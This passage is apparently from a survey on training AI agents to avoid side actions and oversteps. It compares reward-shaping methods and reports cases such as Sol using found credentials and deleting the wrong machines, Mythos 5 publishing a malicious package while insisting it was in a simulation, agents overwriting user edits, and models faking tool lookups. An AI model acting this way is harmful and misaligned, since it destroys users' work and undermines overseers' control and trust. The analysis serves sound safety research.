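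### Comparing runs with and without a tool

A developer can also estimate whether a whole tool was necessary by comparing runs on the same task that did and didn't use it. The difference in success rate, with the tool minus without it, is a rough measure of the tool's value. This method needs no saved states or matching situations, but it is noisy. With four runs of each kind and a success rate of 0.60, the difference has a standard error of about 0.35, which is larger than the password's entire effect.

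The other difficulty is that the agent chose when to use the tool, and more runs don't solve this. In the earlier example of careful and hasty runs, a comparison within the group would credit the formatting tool with +0.18, although reformatting had no effect within either style. Disabling the tool in randomly chosen runs, as EAPO does for its tools, removes this bias because the agent's style no longer determines which runs have the tool.

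The result is still an estimate for the tool rather than for each use of it. An agent can use the same shell to repair the script, copy the data and log in with the password. Disabling the shell would lower the success rate to zero, which would show that the task required the shell but not whether it required any particular command.

### Citations as credit in long searches

Self-Credit, by Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, is meant for searches so long that the agent has to summarise its history to keep working. When the agent writes a summary, it also cites the turns that contained critical evidence. The method then compares the cited turns in successful and failed runs on the same question, treating two searches as the same if they found largely the same documents, and changes the advantage accordingly:

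- If at least two successful runs cite a turn and no failed run does, the turn gets the largest boost.
- If both successful and failed runs cite it, it gets no boost.
- If at least two failed runs cite it and no successful run does, its negative advantage in those runs can be made larger.

Turns that fit none of these cases keep a moderate boost in successful runs and an ordinary advantage in failed ones. The method therefore uses failures to check the agent's own view of what mattered. Without that check, an agent could earn more credit by citing everything.

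The same rules would favour logging in with the password. Suppose four of eight import runs log in, and every run that logs in cites the login. The probability that all four succeed and at least one of the other runs fails is 0.57, and in that case the login gets the largest boost. The corresponding probability is only 0.14 for a backup and 0.11 for reformatting. Yin and colleagues also assume that turns contribute independently to the result, which doesn't hold for a settings file and a login that are useful only together.

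### Results on long tasks

Penalties often reduce the number of actions an agent takes but also lower its success rate somewhat. Finer-grained credit mostly raises the success rate, because it reinforces the specific steps worth repeating. The table gives success rates for models trained from Qwen2.5-7B, with the baselines each paper reports.

| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | GiGPO | Method | WebShop: GRPO | GiGPO | Method |
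|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 73.4% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| AdaStep | 80.5% | 92.7% | 97.7% | 66.1% | 77.6% | 82.4% |

GraphHCA consistently outperforms GRPO by a large margin, especially on ALFWorld. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GraphHCA succeeded on 95.8% of tasks that involve moving two objects, compared with 51.6% for GRPO. These tasks require a longer chain of correct decisions, and a single advantage value for the whole run is least informative when the chain is long.

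Differences between the newer methods are harder to judge. GiGPO's success rate on WebShop ranges from 72.8% to 82.0% across the three papers, which is wider than the gap between most of its successors. HCAPO beats GiGPO by only 0.6 and 1.0 points, and Tan and colleagues took their baseline figures from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. AdaStep's 16-point gain over GRPO on WebShop may be inflated. Its GRPO figure matches the one in Tan and colleagues' table, including the margin of error, but their runs stopped after 15 steps and AdaStep's could take 30. AdaStep's 4.8-point gain over GiGPO is probably a better guide.

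Yin and colleagues tested Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions that require many searches through a fixed collection of documents. Besides GRPO and GiGPO, they compared it with SUPO, which summarises the history without assigning credit to individual steps, and ECHO, which keeps selected turns and credits them in successful runs.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: accuracy | Turns | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Turns |
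|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3% | 13.2 | 27.7% | 10.8 |
| GiGPO | 38.2% | 10.9 | 26.1% | 6.7 |
| SUPO | 36.9% | 40.8 | 32.1% | 13.4 |
| ECHO | 41.4% | 45.8 | 32.1% | 62.6 |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 39.4 | 40.6% | 37.9 |

SUPO is the fairest baseline for measuring the effect of credit because, like Self-Credit, it summarises. Self-Credit beat it by 10.1 points with the larger model and 8.5 with the smaller one, but the test had only 83 questions, so even averages over three training runs are imprecise. A smaller Gemma model trained with Self-Credit scored 39.2% on GAIA and 16.7% on xBench-DeepSearch, two other search benchmarks, compared with 34.3% and 11.3% when trained with GRPO.

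Despite its better credit, Self-Credit produced runs about three times as long as GRPO's. With the larger model, the extra length seems to come from summarising, since SUPO's runs were just as long. With the smaller model, Self-Credit took 37.9 turns and SUPO 13.4, so the credit itself appears to have encouraged more searching. Hard questions may need the extra searching, but each extra turn also gives an agent with wider access another chance to overstep.

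An ablation by Yin and colleagues shows why positive credit needs something to balance it. When they removed the stronger penalty for turns cited only in failed runs, accuracy fell from 47.0% to 34.9% with the larger model and from 40.6% to 26.5% with the smaller one. The smaller model learned to search excessively and failed to commit to an answer, which they attribute to it pursuing the extra credit.

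On BrowseComp-Plus, GiGPO made the smaller model's runs shorter and slightly less accurate than GRPO did. The GiGPO model never opened a document containing the evidence it needed, while the GRPO model did so on 25.3% of questions. On GAIA, GiGPO scored 13.3%, below the untrained model's 23.4%. The results don't establish the cause, but a discount that favours short runs would tend to discourage reading before answering. Step-level credit usually helps on long tasks, but not when the states are hard to match or the extra steps are useful.

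### What the experiments count

The main results for HCAPO, GraphHCA, AdaStep and Self-Credit don't include a side-action rate. HCAPO comes closest by measuring redundant actions, which became less common on WebShop during training. But an action counts as redundant if the model gives it a low hindsight score, and HCAPO trains the agent using those same scores. A falling count could mean that the agent wastes fewer steps, or only that its actions now score as more typical. Run length is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the scores. HCAPO's runs averaged about 5.8 steps on WebShop, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

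Shorter runs suggest fewer neutral actions, but not necessarily fewer oversteps. The existing environments could test this more directly. Because ALFWorld is a simulator, a program could compare the household before and after each run and count the objects that the agent moved or changed unnecessarily. Washing the pot would then count as a side action even in a successful run. Testing for oversteps that help the agent would require adding a forbidden shortcut, such as an off-limits cupboard that holds a quicker solution, because the ordinary tasks set few limits for an agent to break.

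## Combining a side-action penalty with the task reward

A developer who can detect side actions, whether by counting calls, using a judge or comparing files, still has to decide how to combine the penalty with the task reward. The obvious choice is to subtract the penalty. Under GRPO, the penalty's effect then depends less on its size than on how the other runs in the group scored.

### How GRPO rescales a charge

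Suppose all eight runs on the import script succeed. One of them logs in with the password, and the developer subtracts a charge $c$ from its reward. The mean reward is $1 - c/8$ and the standard deviation is $c\sqrt{7}/8$, so the advantage of that run is

$$A = \frac{-\tfrac{7}{8}\,c}{\tfrac{\sqrt{7}}{8}\,c} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

The charge cancels out, so subtracting 0.01 has the same effect as subtracting 10. (Programs that use the other common formula for the standard deviation, with $n-1$ in place of $n$, get −2.47.)

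If four runs succeed and four fail, the difference between success and failure sets the standard deviation at about 0.5. A charge of 0.01 then hardly matters:

| Successes in the group | Clean success | Success with the login, charged 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | +0.35 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.005 | +0.985 |
| 1 of 8 | none in the group | +2.65 |

If one of the eight runs fails, the advantage of the overstepping run changes from −2.65 to +0.35. GRPO therefore penalizes side actions heavily on easy tasks and barely on hard ones, even though overstepping is more useful when the permitted route often fails. When the import agent uses the password half the time, all eight runs succeed in only 10% of groups. Averaged over all groups, a penalty of 0.01 lowers the expected push toward using the password from +0.15 to about +0.10, so the agent still learns to use it more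 often.

On easy tasks, the same rescaling can eliminate useful precautions. Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time without a backup and 98% with one, makes a backup in half its runs, and pays 0.001 per action. By the break-even rule the backup should survive, because its gain is thirty times its cost. But about 75% of groups contain only successes, and in those groups the backup is the only thing that lowers a run's reward. The expected push on making backups goes from +0.02 to −0.33. (This assumes that the runs are otherwise equally long. Other differences in length would dilute the effect.)

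The simplest fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. A penalty of 0.01 then lowers the run's advantage by about 0.009 in every group, regardless of how much the group's rewards vary. The developer still has to choose a penalty large enough to matter.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, keep the division but apply it to each reward on its own. With $S$ for success (1 or 0) and $V$ for an overstep (1 if the run contains one), the advantage is

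$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S)} \;-\; w\,\frac{V_i - \text{mean}(V)}{\text{std}(V)}$$

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

In the group with four successes and four failures, the overstepping run now gets $1 - 2.65w$ before that final step. At $w = 1$ that is −1.65, while a clean success gets +1.38 and a clean failure gets −0.62. When $w$ is above about 0.66, a successful run with the login ranks below a clean failure. Training discourages the login on both hard and easy tasks, and the developer sets how strongly by choosing $w$.

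Liu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary GRPO on three kinds of task, each with at least one secondary reward that a program could check:

| Task and model size | Task score: GRPO | GDPO | Secondary measure: GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | 30.2% | 32.8% | Correct format: 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | 39.2% | 40.9% | Correct format: 81.6% | 82.2% |
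| AIME maths, 1.5 billion | 23.1% | 29.4% | Answers too long: 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME maths, 7 billion | 50.2% | 53.1% | Answers too long: 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests programming, 7 billion | 65.6% | 65.6% | Programs with bugs: 3.9% | 2.5% |

The gains are modest but appear in nearly every comparison, and the tool-calling figures are averages of five runs. On AIME, the models scored 29.8% and 55.4% before training and lower after training with either method, so obeying the length limit reduced their accuracy.

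GRPO without the division did badly in the same tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.3% on tool calling and produced the correct format 0% of the time. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the correctness reward probably outweighed the format reward. A developer who drops the division has to put the rewards on comparable scales by hand.

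*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies GDPO to a search agent, but format and length are very different from scope. Separate normalisation corrects the balance between task reward and penalty but loses information about how serious each violation was, which matters more for oversteps than for format or length. If one run in a group reformats a file and the rest do nothing wrong, that run gets −2.65$w$, the same as if it had deleted the user's notes. A run that a judge flags by mistake also gets −2.65$w$ if it is the only one flagged in its group.

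### Sums, products and gates

Developers also use different formulas to combine the penalty with the task reward before any normalisation. The table shows four of these formulas applied to a successful run with one overstep and a failed run with none. The last column gives both runs' advantages under ordinary GRPO, in the group with four successes (one with an overstep) and four failures without oversteps.

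| Method | Reward | Success, one overstep | Failure, no overstep | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w$ = 0.5 | $S - wV$ | 0.5 | 0 | +0.13 and −0.94 |
| Product, safety score $s$ = 0.5 | $S \cdot s$ | 0.5 | 0 | +0.13 and −0.94 |
| Gate | $S(1-V)$ | 0 | 0 | −0.77 and −0.77 |
| Constraint, multiplier at 0 | $S - \lambda V$ | 1 | 0 | +1.00 and −1.00 |
| Constraint, multiplier at 1.2 | $S - \lambda V$ | −0.2 | 0 | −1.08 and −0.69 |

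If all eight runs succeed and only one oversteps, the overstepping run gets −2.65 in every row except the one with the multiplier at 0. The choice of formula therefore matters mainly on tasks where the agent sometimes fails.

A weighted sum penalizes an overstep even if the run fails. Its break-even point for the password is again 0.30. On a task with no permitted route, like those in ScopeBench, $w$ must exceed 1 before the penalty outweighs the task reward from a forbidden action that always works.

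*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its chat models with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Severe violations get a safety score of 0, and borderline ones get an intermediate score. Using the password raises the success rate from 0.60 to 0.90, so it increases the average reward only if its safety score is above two-thirds.

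The helpfulness score also gives credit for indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives. An import agent that stops, reports that it needs database access and proposes how to get it might earn 0.4 instead of 0. The agent could then learn from tasks where every permitted route fails. Yuan and colleagues found in a controlled comparison with refusal training that the product made models safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and more helpful overall. But their reward models score the user's prompt and the final response. For an agent, the safety model would also need the log of actions, because the agent's summary of the repair may omit the login.

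Multiplying the task reward by a second score can also improve very little on the task reward alone. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) multiplied the correctness of maths answers by a judge's score for the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way peaked at 46.7% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 46.3% for correctness alone. They attribute the small gain to the gap between right and wrong answers dominating the normalised reward, as it does with the 0.01 penalty. Accuracy reached 51.3% when they normalised the two scores separately, and the reasoning score only among correct answers.

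A gate voids the whole reward after a violation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, used one when training models to look up safety rules with a tool. Models sometimes invented the rules and pretended to have looked them up. Any such answer received a reward of 0, while an ordinary faulty lookup reduced the reward by 0.4. Reinforcement learning with this reward and a reweighting of advantages raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 97.2% to 99.0% and cut needless refusals from 15.0% to 4.3%. The experiment doesn't isolate the gate's effect, but a similar split is sensible for agents. The reward could be voided when an agent deletes the notes, with a small amount subtracted when it reformats them.

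Gates need a very accurate detector. The judge described earlier, which raises false alarms on 3% of innocent steps, would void 70% of clean 40-step runs. Gates also don't discourage further oversteps after the first, because the reward is already 0, or oversteps in failed runs, which earn 0 anyway. Multiplying the task reward by a safety score leaves the same two gaps when the safety score is 0.

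Liu and colleagues tested the opposite gate, giving short answers their bonus only if they were correct. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Giving the agent a bonus for respecting limits only when it succeeds would also put the task first, because a run that used the password would still earn the full task reward and an honest failure would earn nothing.

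### A multiplier that rises until the rate meets a target

With a constraint, the developer chooses an acceptable side-action rate $d$ instead of a price. Training maximises success subject to that limit, using the reward $S - \lambda V$ and adjusting the multiplier after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{V} - d)\right)$$

$\bar{V}$ is the share of runs in the batch with an overstep, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. If the import agent uses the password in half its runs, the target is 5% and $\eta$ is 0.05, the multiplier rises by 0.0225 per batch. It passes the break-even point of 0.30 after 14 batches, without the developer having to know that point in advance. From then on, without GRPO's rescaling, using the password no longer increases the net reward.

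GRPO's normalisation can cancel the effect of the penalty multiplier. In a group where every run succeeds, the overstepping run gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the multiplier is 0.001 or 1. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove a general version of this result and normalise each signal separately before applying the multiplier.

Both versions were tested on a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that plans a car's path. The target was 99% compliance with each of three rules: cause no collisions, stay in the drivable area, and drive in the right direction. The table shows results on difficult real scenes.

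| Training | Stays on drivable area | Progress along route | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Gated reward | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Fixed equal weights, rewards summed first | 62.5% | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| Multiplier, rewards summed first | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Multiplier, separate normalisation | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With fixed equal weights, the model made more progress by leaving the road more often, much as the import agent succeeds more often by using the password. The gate barely improved compliance with the drivable-area rule compared with no reinforcement learning, and it lowered the overall score. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the model getting no learning signal once a plan breaks one rule. The multiplier with separate normalisation gave the best overall score on these scenes, but with somewhat less progress,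 and compliance on the test scenes stayed below 99% for all three rules.

Researchers have also begun applying constraints to language-model agents that talk to people or call tools. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) trains customer-service agents with a cap on the average compensation they hand out. Its multiplier responds to both current and accumulated excess, which reduces the swings that a simple update can cause. *CAPO* (2026) puts multipliers on excess tool use and on how often the agent asks a human for help. It trains a second model to rewrite the agent's system prompt and leaves the agent's weights frozen, while a comparison method trains the agent with fixed penalties. A limit on asking for help could easily make oversteps worse, because the import agent should ask before it logs in.

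None of these limits applies to the side-action rate. *HIPO* (2026) comes closer for language models in general, because its multiplier rises while compliance with the system prompt is below a threshold, and a system prompt can specify which data and tools the model may not use.

The main objection to multipliers is that they control an average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty partly for this reason, and *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) also distinguishes a limit on expected cost from a limit on every request. If one task in twenty leaves a password within reach, an agent can use it every time and still meet a 5% target. A single multiplier also removes the least useful oversteps first. A multiplier of 0.30 eliminates oversteps that add 0.10 to the chance of success but leaves those that add 0.50. Separate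 targets for different kinds of task would help, particularly for tasks the developer knows contain a tempting shortcut.

### When to start charging

If the penalty applies from the first training step, the agent can learn to satisfy the easy requirement and neglect the hard one. When Liu and colleagues rewarded maths answers for being both correct and short, the models learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, and correctness fell before it recovered. An untrained agent can most easily avoid overstepping by doing very little, but then it doesn't learn how to repair the script. KnowCoder-A1's scores also fell further when step penalties applied from the start.

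A developer who waits until the agent is fully competent before adding the penalty may need many times as much training to undo an unrequested habit. If the import agent uses the password in half its runs, the separately normalised penalty, at a weight of 1, lowers the log-odds of that habit by 0.46 per group. At 95% use the reduction is 0.12, and at 99% it is 0.03, because 92% of groups then contain no clean run to compare.

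Wang and colleagues' reweighting could help a little here, because it gives more weight to whichever behaviour is rarer in the group. If seven runs use the password and one doesn't, its basic form would give the clean run seven times the weight of each of the others, before any cap. But if the clean run fails the task, the method also magnifies that run's negative advantage, and it can't help in a group with no clean run.

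If the developer simply adds a fixed penalty to the reward, its effect arrives late and abruptly, without the developer having planned it. When the agent succeeds 60% of the time, fewer than 2% of groups contain only successes, so a small penalty has almost no effect. At 95% success, two-thirds of groups contain only successes, and the same penalty dominates in those groups.

A multiplier adapts better because it stays low while the agent rarely oversteps and rises when a problem appears. In the driving experiment, compliance with the drivable-area rule improved within about 1,000 steps. The collision multiplier rose sharply at around 2,500 steps, after collisions had become more common. This delay is a drawback if the overstep can spread quickly. A reasonable compromise would be to apply a modest, separately normalised penalty as soon as the agent can complete some tasks, and let a multiplier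 raise it if the side-action rate climbs. No experiment here tests that schedule on oversteps.

### Process reward only for failed runs

Some developers add a process score to only part of each group. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), the Agents-A1 Team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory describes a 35-billion-parameter agent for long tasks. For tool calling, a language model checks each run against a list of criteria, and the process score is the share that the run satisfies. The advantage is

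$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ failed}] \cdot A_i^{\text{proc}}$$

where the team normalises the process score only among failed runs. A successful run already satisfies every criterion, the team argues, so adding its process score would count the same achievement twice. Among failures, the score distinguishes a near miss from a run that went nowhere.

Applying the criteria only when the task fails is reasonable for measuring progress but not for enforcing scope, because an agent can succeed while exceeding its limits. The more an overstep helps the agent succeed, the less often the agent is penalized for it. Suppose the developer adds a criterion against using credentials the user didn't supply. The import agent succeeds in 90% of the runs in which it logs in with the password, so the criterion doesn't apply in 90% of those runs. Reformatting the file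 leaves success at 60%, so that overstep goes unpenalized in only 60% of runs.

The team's results can't show whether this happened, because the scores don't count side actions. The team's tool-calling model scored 82.5% on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, while the original Qwen model scored 32.5% when the team reran it. But Qwen's developers report 81.2% for the original model, and the team's comparison covers imitation training as well as reinforcement learning.

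The choice of training tasks can also weaken a penalty on side actions. For its search agent, the team kept only questions that the model answered correctly some of the time. This saves computation, but the search reward also includes small penalties for repeated queries and overlong searches, and GRPO gives such penalties the most weight in groups where every attempt succeeds. Removing easy tasks from an agent's training would likewise weaken a small penalty for unrequested actions.

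The Agents-A1 Team credits *PAPO* for its asymmetric design, but Tan and colleagues did the opposite and scored reasoning only in correct answers. A scope score applied only to successful runs would penalize the login in a successful repair if another successful run in the group had stayed within the limits. If the only successful run in the group used the password, that run would keep its full advantage of +2.65. The method also wouldn't penalize any overstep in a failed run, including the deletion of the user's notes.

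In the maths experiments, scoring all the answers gave 49.6%, slightly below the 51.3% for scoring only the correct ones. Wrong answers had a process score of 0, so including them mostly repeated the information about correctness. A scope score avoids this because an agent can stay within scope or overstep in both failed and successful runs. For side actions, a developer should therefore normalise the score over all the runs in the group, so that the login counts against the agent whether or not the import script works afterwards.

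## Building limits into the training environment: developers' results

A developer can build a limit into the training task. The environment contains something that the agent must leave alone, a program checks whether the agent did so, and the reward depends on the result. This avoids the need for a detector that works on every task, which a general penalty for side actions would require. Because the developer chose the limit in advance, nobody has to work out afterwards which actions the user would have allowed.

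### A planted password

On the import script, the developer could plant a working database password in the neighbouring file, log every connection, and add a bonus $b$ to the reward of any run that never logs in. The expected push on using the password is then

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = q(1-q)(0.30 - b)$$

A bonus of 0.50 makes this overstep rarer. The agent still gains 0.03 by making the backup, because copying the data doesn't trigger the check. An agent that attempts the repair within the limits earns 1.10 on average, while one that stops at once earns 0.50, so the bonus doesn't make giving up the better choice.

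The method's main weakness is that the check may not cover every task. If only a share $f$ of the training tasks with a usable password have the check, and the agent can't tell which ones, using the password is worth $0.30 - fb$ on average, where $b$ is the bonus. With a bonus of 0.50, the developer would have to add the check to more than 60% of these tasks before training made the agent use the password less. If the agent can recognise the tasks with the check, perhaps because the planted file looks artificial, it can learn to leave the password alone in those tasks and still use it in the others. The method's value therefore depends on how well what the agent learns from one planted limit generalizes to limits that no program checks.

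### OpenAI's simulated user

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models for coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the run. While training GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it therefore had a "user model" make conflicting edits as the agent worked. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the agent received positive reinforcement if it did not revert those edits. OpenAI does not say how large this reward was or how it was combined with the task reward.

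The import agent could face the same situation if the user changed how the script reads dates during the repair and the agent's tests started to fail. The quickest fix would be to restore the agent's own version of the file, which would erase the user's change. Outcome reward would reinforce this unrequested action because the tests would pass again.

OpenAI repeated the training for the next two Codex models, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It also created a destructive-actions evaluation, which measures how well a model preserves the user's changes. The table combines scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Higher scores are better.

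| Model | Avoidance, Nov 2025 card | Avoidance, Apr 2026 card | Avoidance, Jul 2026 card | Avoidance and correct result, Jul 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | – | 0.76 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.88 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 0.86 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
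| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The scores rose over time, but it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the simulated user. GPT-5.1-Codex scored 4 points higher than GPT-5-Codex, a gain that OpenAI doesn't attribute to the new training. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max then scored 5 points higher than GPT-5.1-Codex.

The biggest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI used the same training as before but also added instructions to its command-line tool telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI confirms that it evaluated earlier models with extra prompting of this kind. These instructions could therefore account for much of the jump.

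OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwrites without extra cautious prompting, while also trying to make them more autonomous. Sol, the largest of the three models, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoidance and matched it on the combined measure. OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 kept its cautious prompt in this comparison. If it did, Sol achieved through training alone most of what GPT-5.5 achieved with both training and a prompt. That would be useful because trained behavior still applies when another developer writes the prompt.

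The combined measure is close to clean success, but overwrites are the only unrequested actions it counts. If it gives the share of runs that both avoided overwrites and produced a correct result, then Sol was correct in 53% of its runs without an overwrite, and GPT-5.5 in 50%. OpenAI doesn't report how often the models were correct in runs with an overwrite, so outsiders can't tell whether overwriting helped the agent, as using the password does, or was carelessness.

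### Undoing the agent's own work

OpenAI also tested what happens when an agent has to undo its own changes after a long run while the user's changes sit in the same files. OpenAI reports two further scores for this, shown here beside avoidance from the same card:

| Model | Avoidance | User's work preserved | Perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
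| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at leaving a user's edits alone during ordinary work, but worse at protecting them when it had to clean up. The improvement did not carry over even though both tests concern nearly the same side action, destroying a user's edits.

OpenAI trained agents to revert their own changes after long runs while protecting a simulated user's work. The score for perfect reversion rose from 0.18 in GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.52 in GPT-5.5, but the score for protecting the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. GPT-5.4 Thinking had apparently often protected the user's work by leaving some of its own changes in place. Most of the improvement in protecting users' work had already come with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI doesn't explain what caused it.

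### Sol's other oversteps

However, OpenAI also reports in the GPT-5.6 card that Sol went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did in coding work.

To compare the models, OpenAI took the beginnings of real coding sessions by its own staff and had each model continue from the same point. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then read each continuation, including the agent's reasoning, and rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's actual use inside the company.

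Two of OpenAI's examples are close to the worked example here. In one, a remote job couldn't read its cloud files. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running, so Sol searched hidden caches for credentials, copied access tokens to the remote machine and restarted the job. This is essentially the same as the case of the import agent and the password. In the other, a user authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three different machines, killed their active processes and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might be lost.

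Sol therefore destroyed, or at least endangered, the kind of work its training was supposed to protect. In training for the earlier Codex models, the protected edits were in the files the agent was working on, but here they were on machines it had picked by mistake.

OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest levels of reasoning effort is part of the cause. It also saw stronger effects when the system prompt emphasised persistence. Persistence often raises an agent's outcome reward, so this explanation is consistent with earned reinforcement, but OpenAI reports no experiment that tests the explanation. It advises users to supervise Sol's coding work, particularly in long runs.

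A similar pattern may have appeared one release earlier. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi read OpenAI's charts as showing that GPT-5.5 took more misaligned agentic actions than GPT-5.4, which he called backsliding. The avoidance score rose from 0.86 to 0.90 between those two models.

The comparison can't show that training against overwrites does nothing for other limits, because Sol and GPT-5.5 differ in many ways besides this training and OpenAI reports no version of Sol without it. The training may have improved Sol's respect for other limits but been outweighed by its greater persistence, in which case Sol would have overstepped even more without the training. Or the push for autonomy may have encouraged overstepping while the overwrite training held it back in one area. To separate these possibilities, OpenAI would have to branch two models from one checkpoint, train only one with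 the simulated user, and compare how often each uses credentials it finds.

The two results show that a good avoidance score is a poor guide to whether an agent respects limits in general. The scores also come from very different situations, since the avoidance test deliberately puts data in the agent's way, while the simulation uses ordinary company work, where serious oversteps are rare.

### Anthropic's impossible tasks

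Anthropic has come closer to the branching experiment. In an assessment updated in September 2026, it examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

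Anthropic trains its models partly in "alignment environments" that teach limits. In one design, it makes an ordinary training task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The agent earns reward only if it accepts failure and does not try to get around the obstacle. For the import script, the developer could make the repair impossible without live data and reward the agent for stopping and reporting this. With an outcome reward, the agent would never be rewarded for stopping, because the tests would fail.

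Such tasks might teach an agent to give up too easily, and Anthropic had weak evidence that its early versions of them made models lazier. This effect isn't inevitable, because an agent that tries the permitted routes before stopping loses nothing on the impossible tasks and still earns its usual reward on the others.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with the early alignment environments and one without them. The second version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

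Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that removing the environments was "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". It no longer thinks the environments were particularly responsible for laziness, and it believes removing them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

In one experiment, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, trained a second branch from it with more alignment environments, and compared that branch with the final model. An automated auditor put both models through simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and a grader scored their reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

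| Model | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 6 | about 5.2 |
| Final Mythos 5 | 4 | about 4.1 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2 | about 2.8 |

The shared starting point makes this much better evidence about cause than a comparison of two releases. Ordinary training lowered the mean by about 1.1 points, so the extra environments account for at most 1.3 points of the branch's 2.4-point improvement.

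Even that share isn't certain, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the two branches had the same penalty for clarifying questions. A penalty for asking gives an agent more reason to rationalize a convenient answer. The added environments were also broader than the early ones Anthropic had removed, so the experiment doesn't directly retest the original decision. Finally, the score rates a model's reasoning rather than its actions. A model could reason more honestly and still overstep, although the PyPI incident makes a link between the two plausible.

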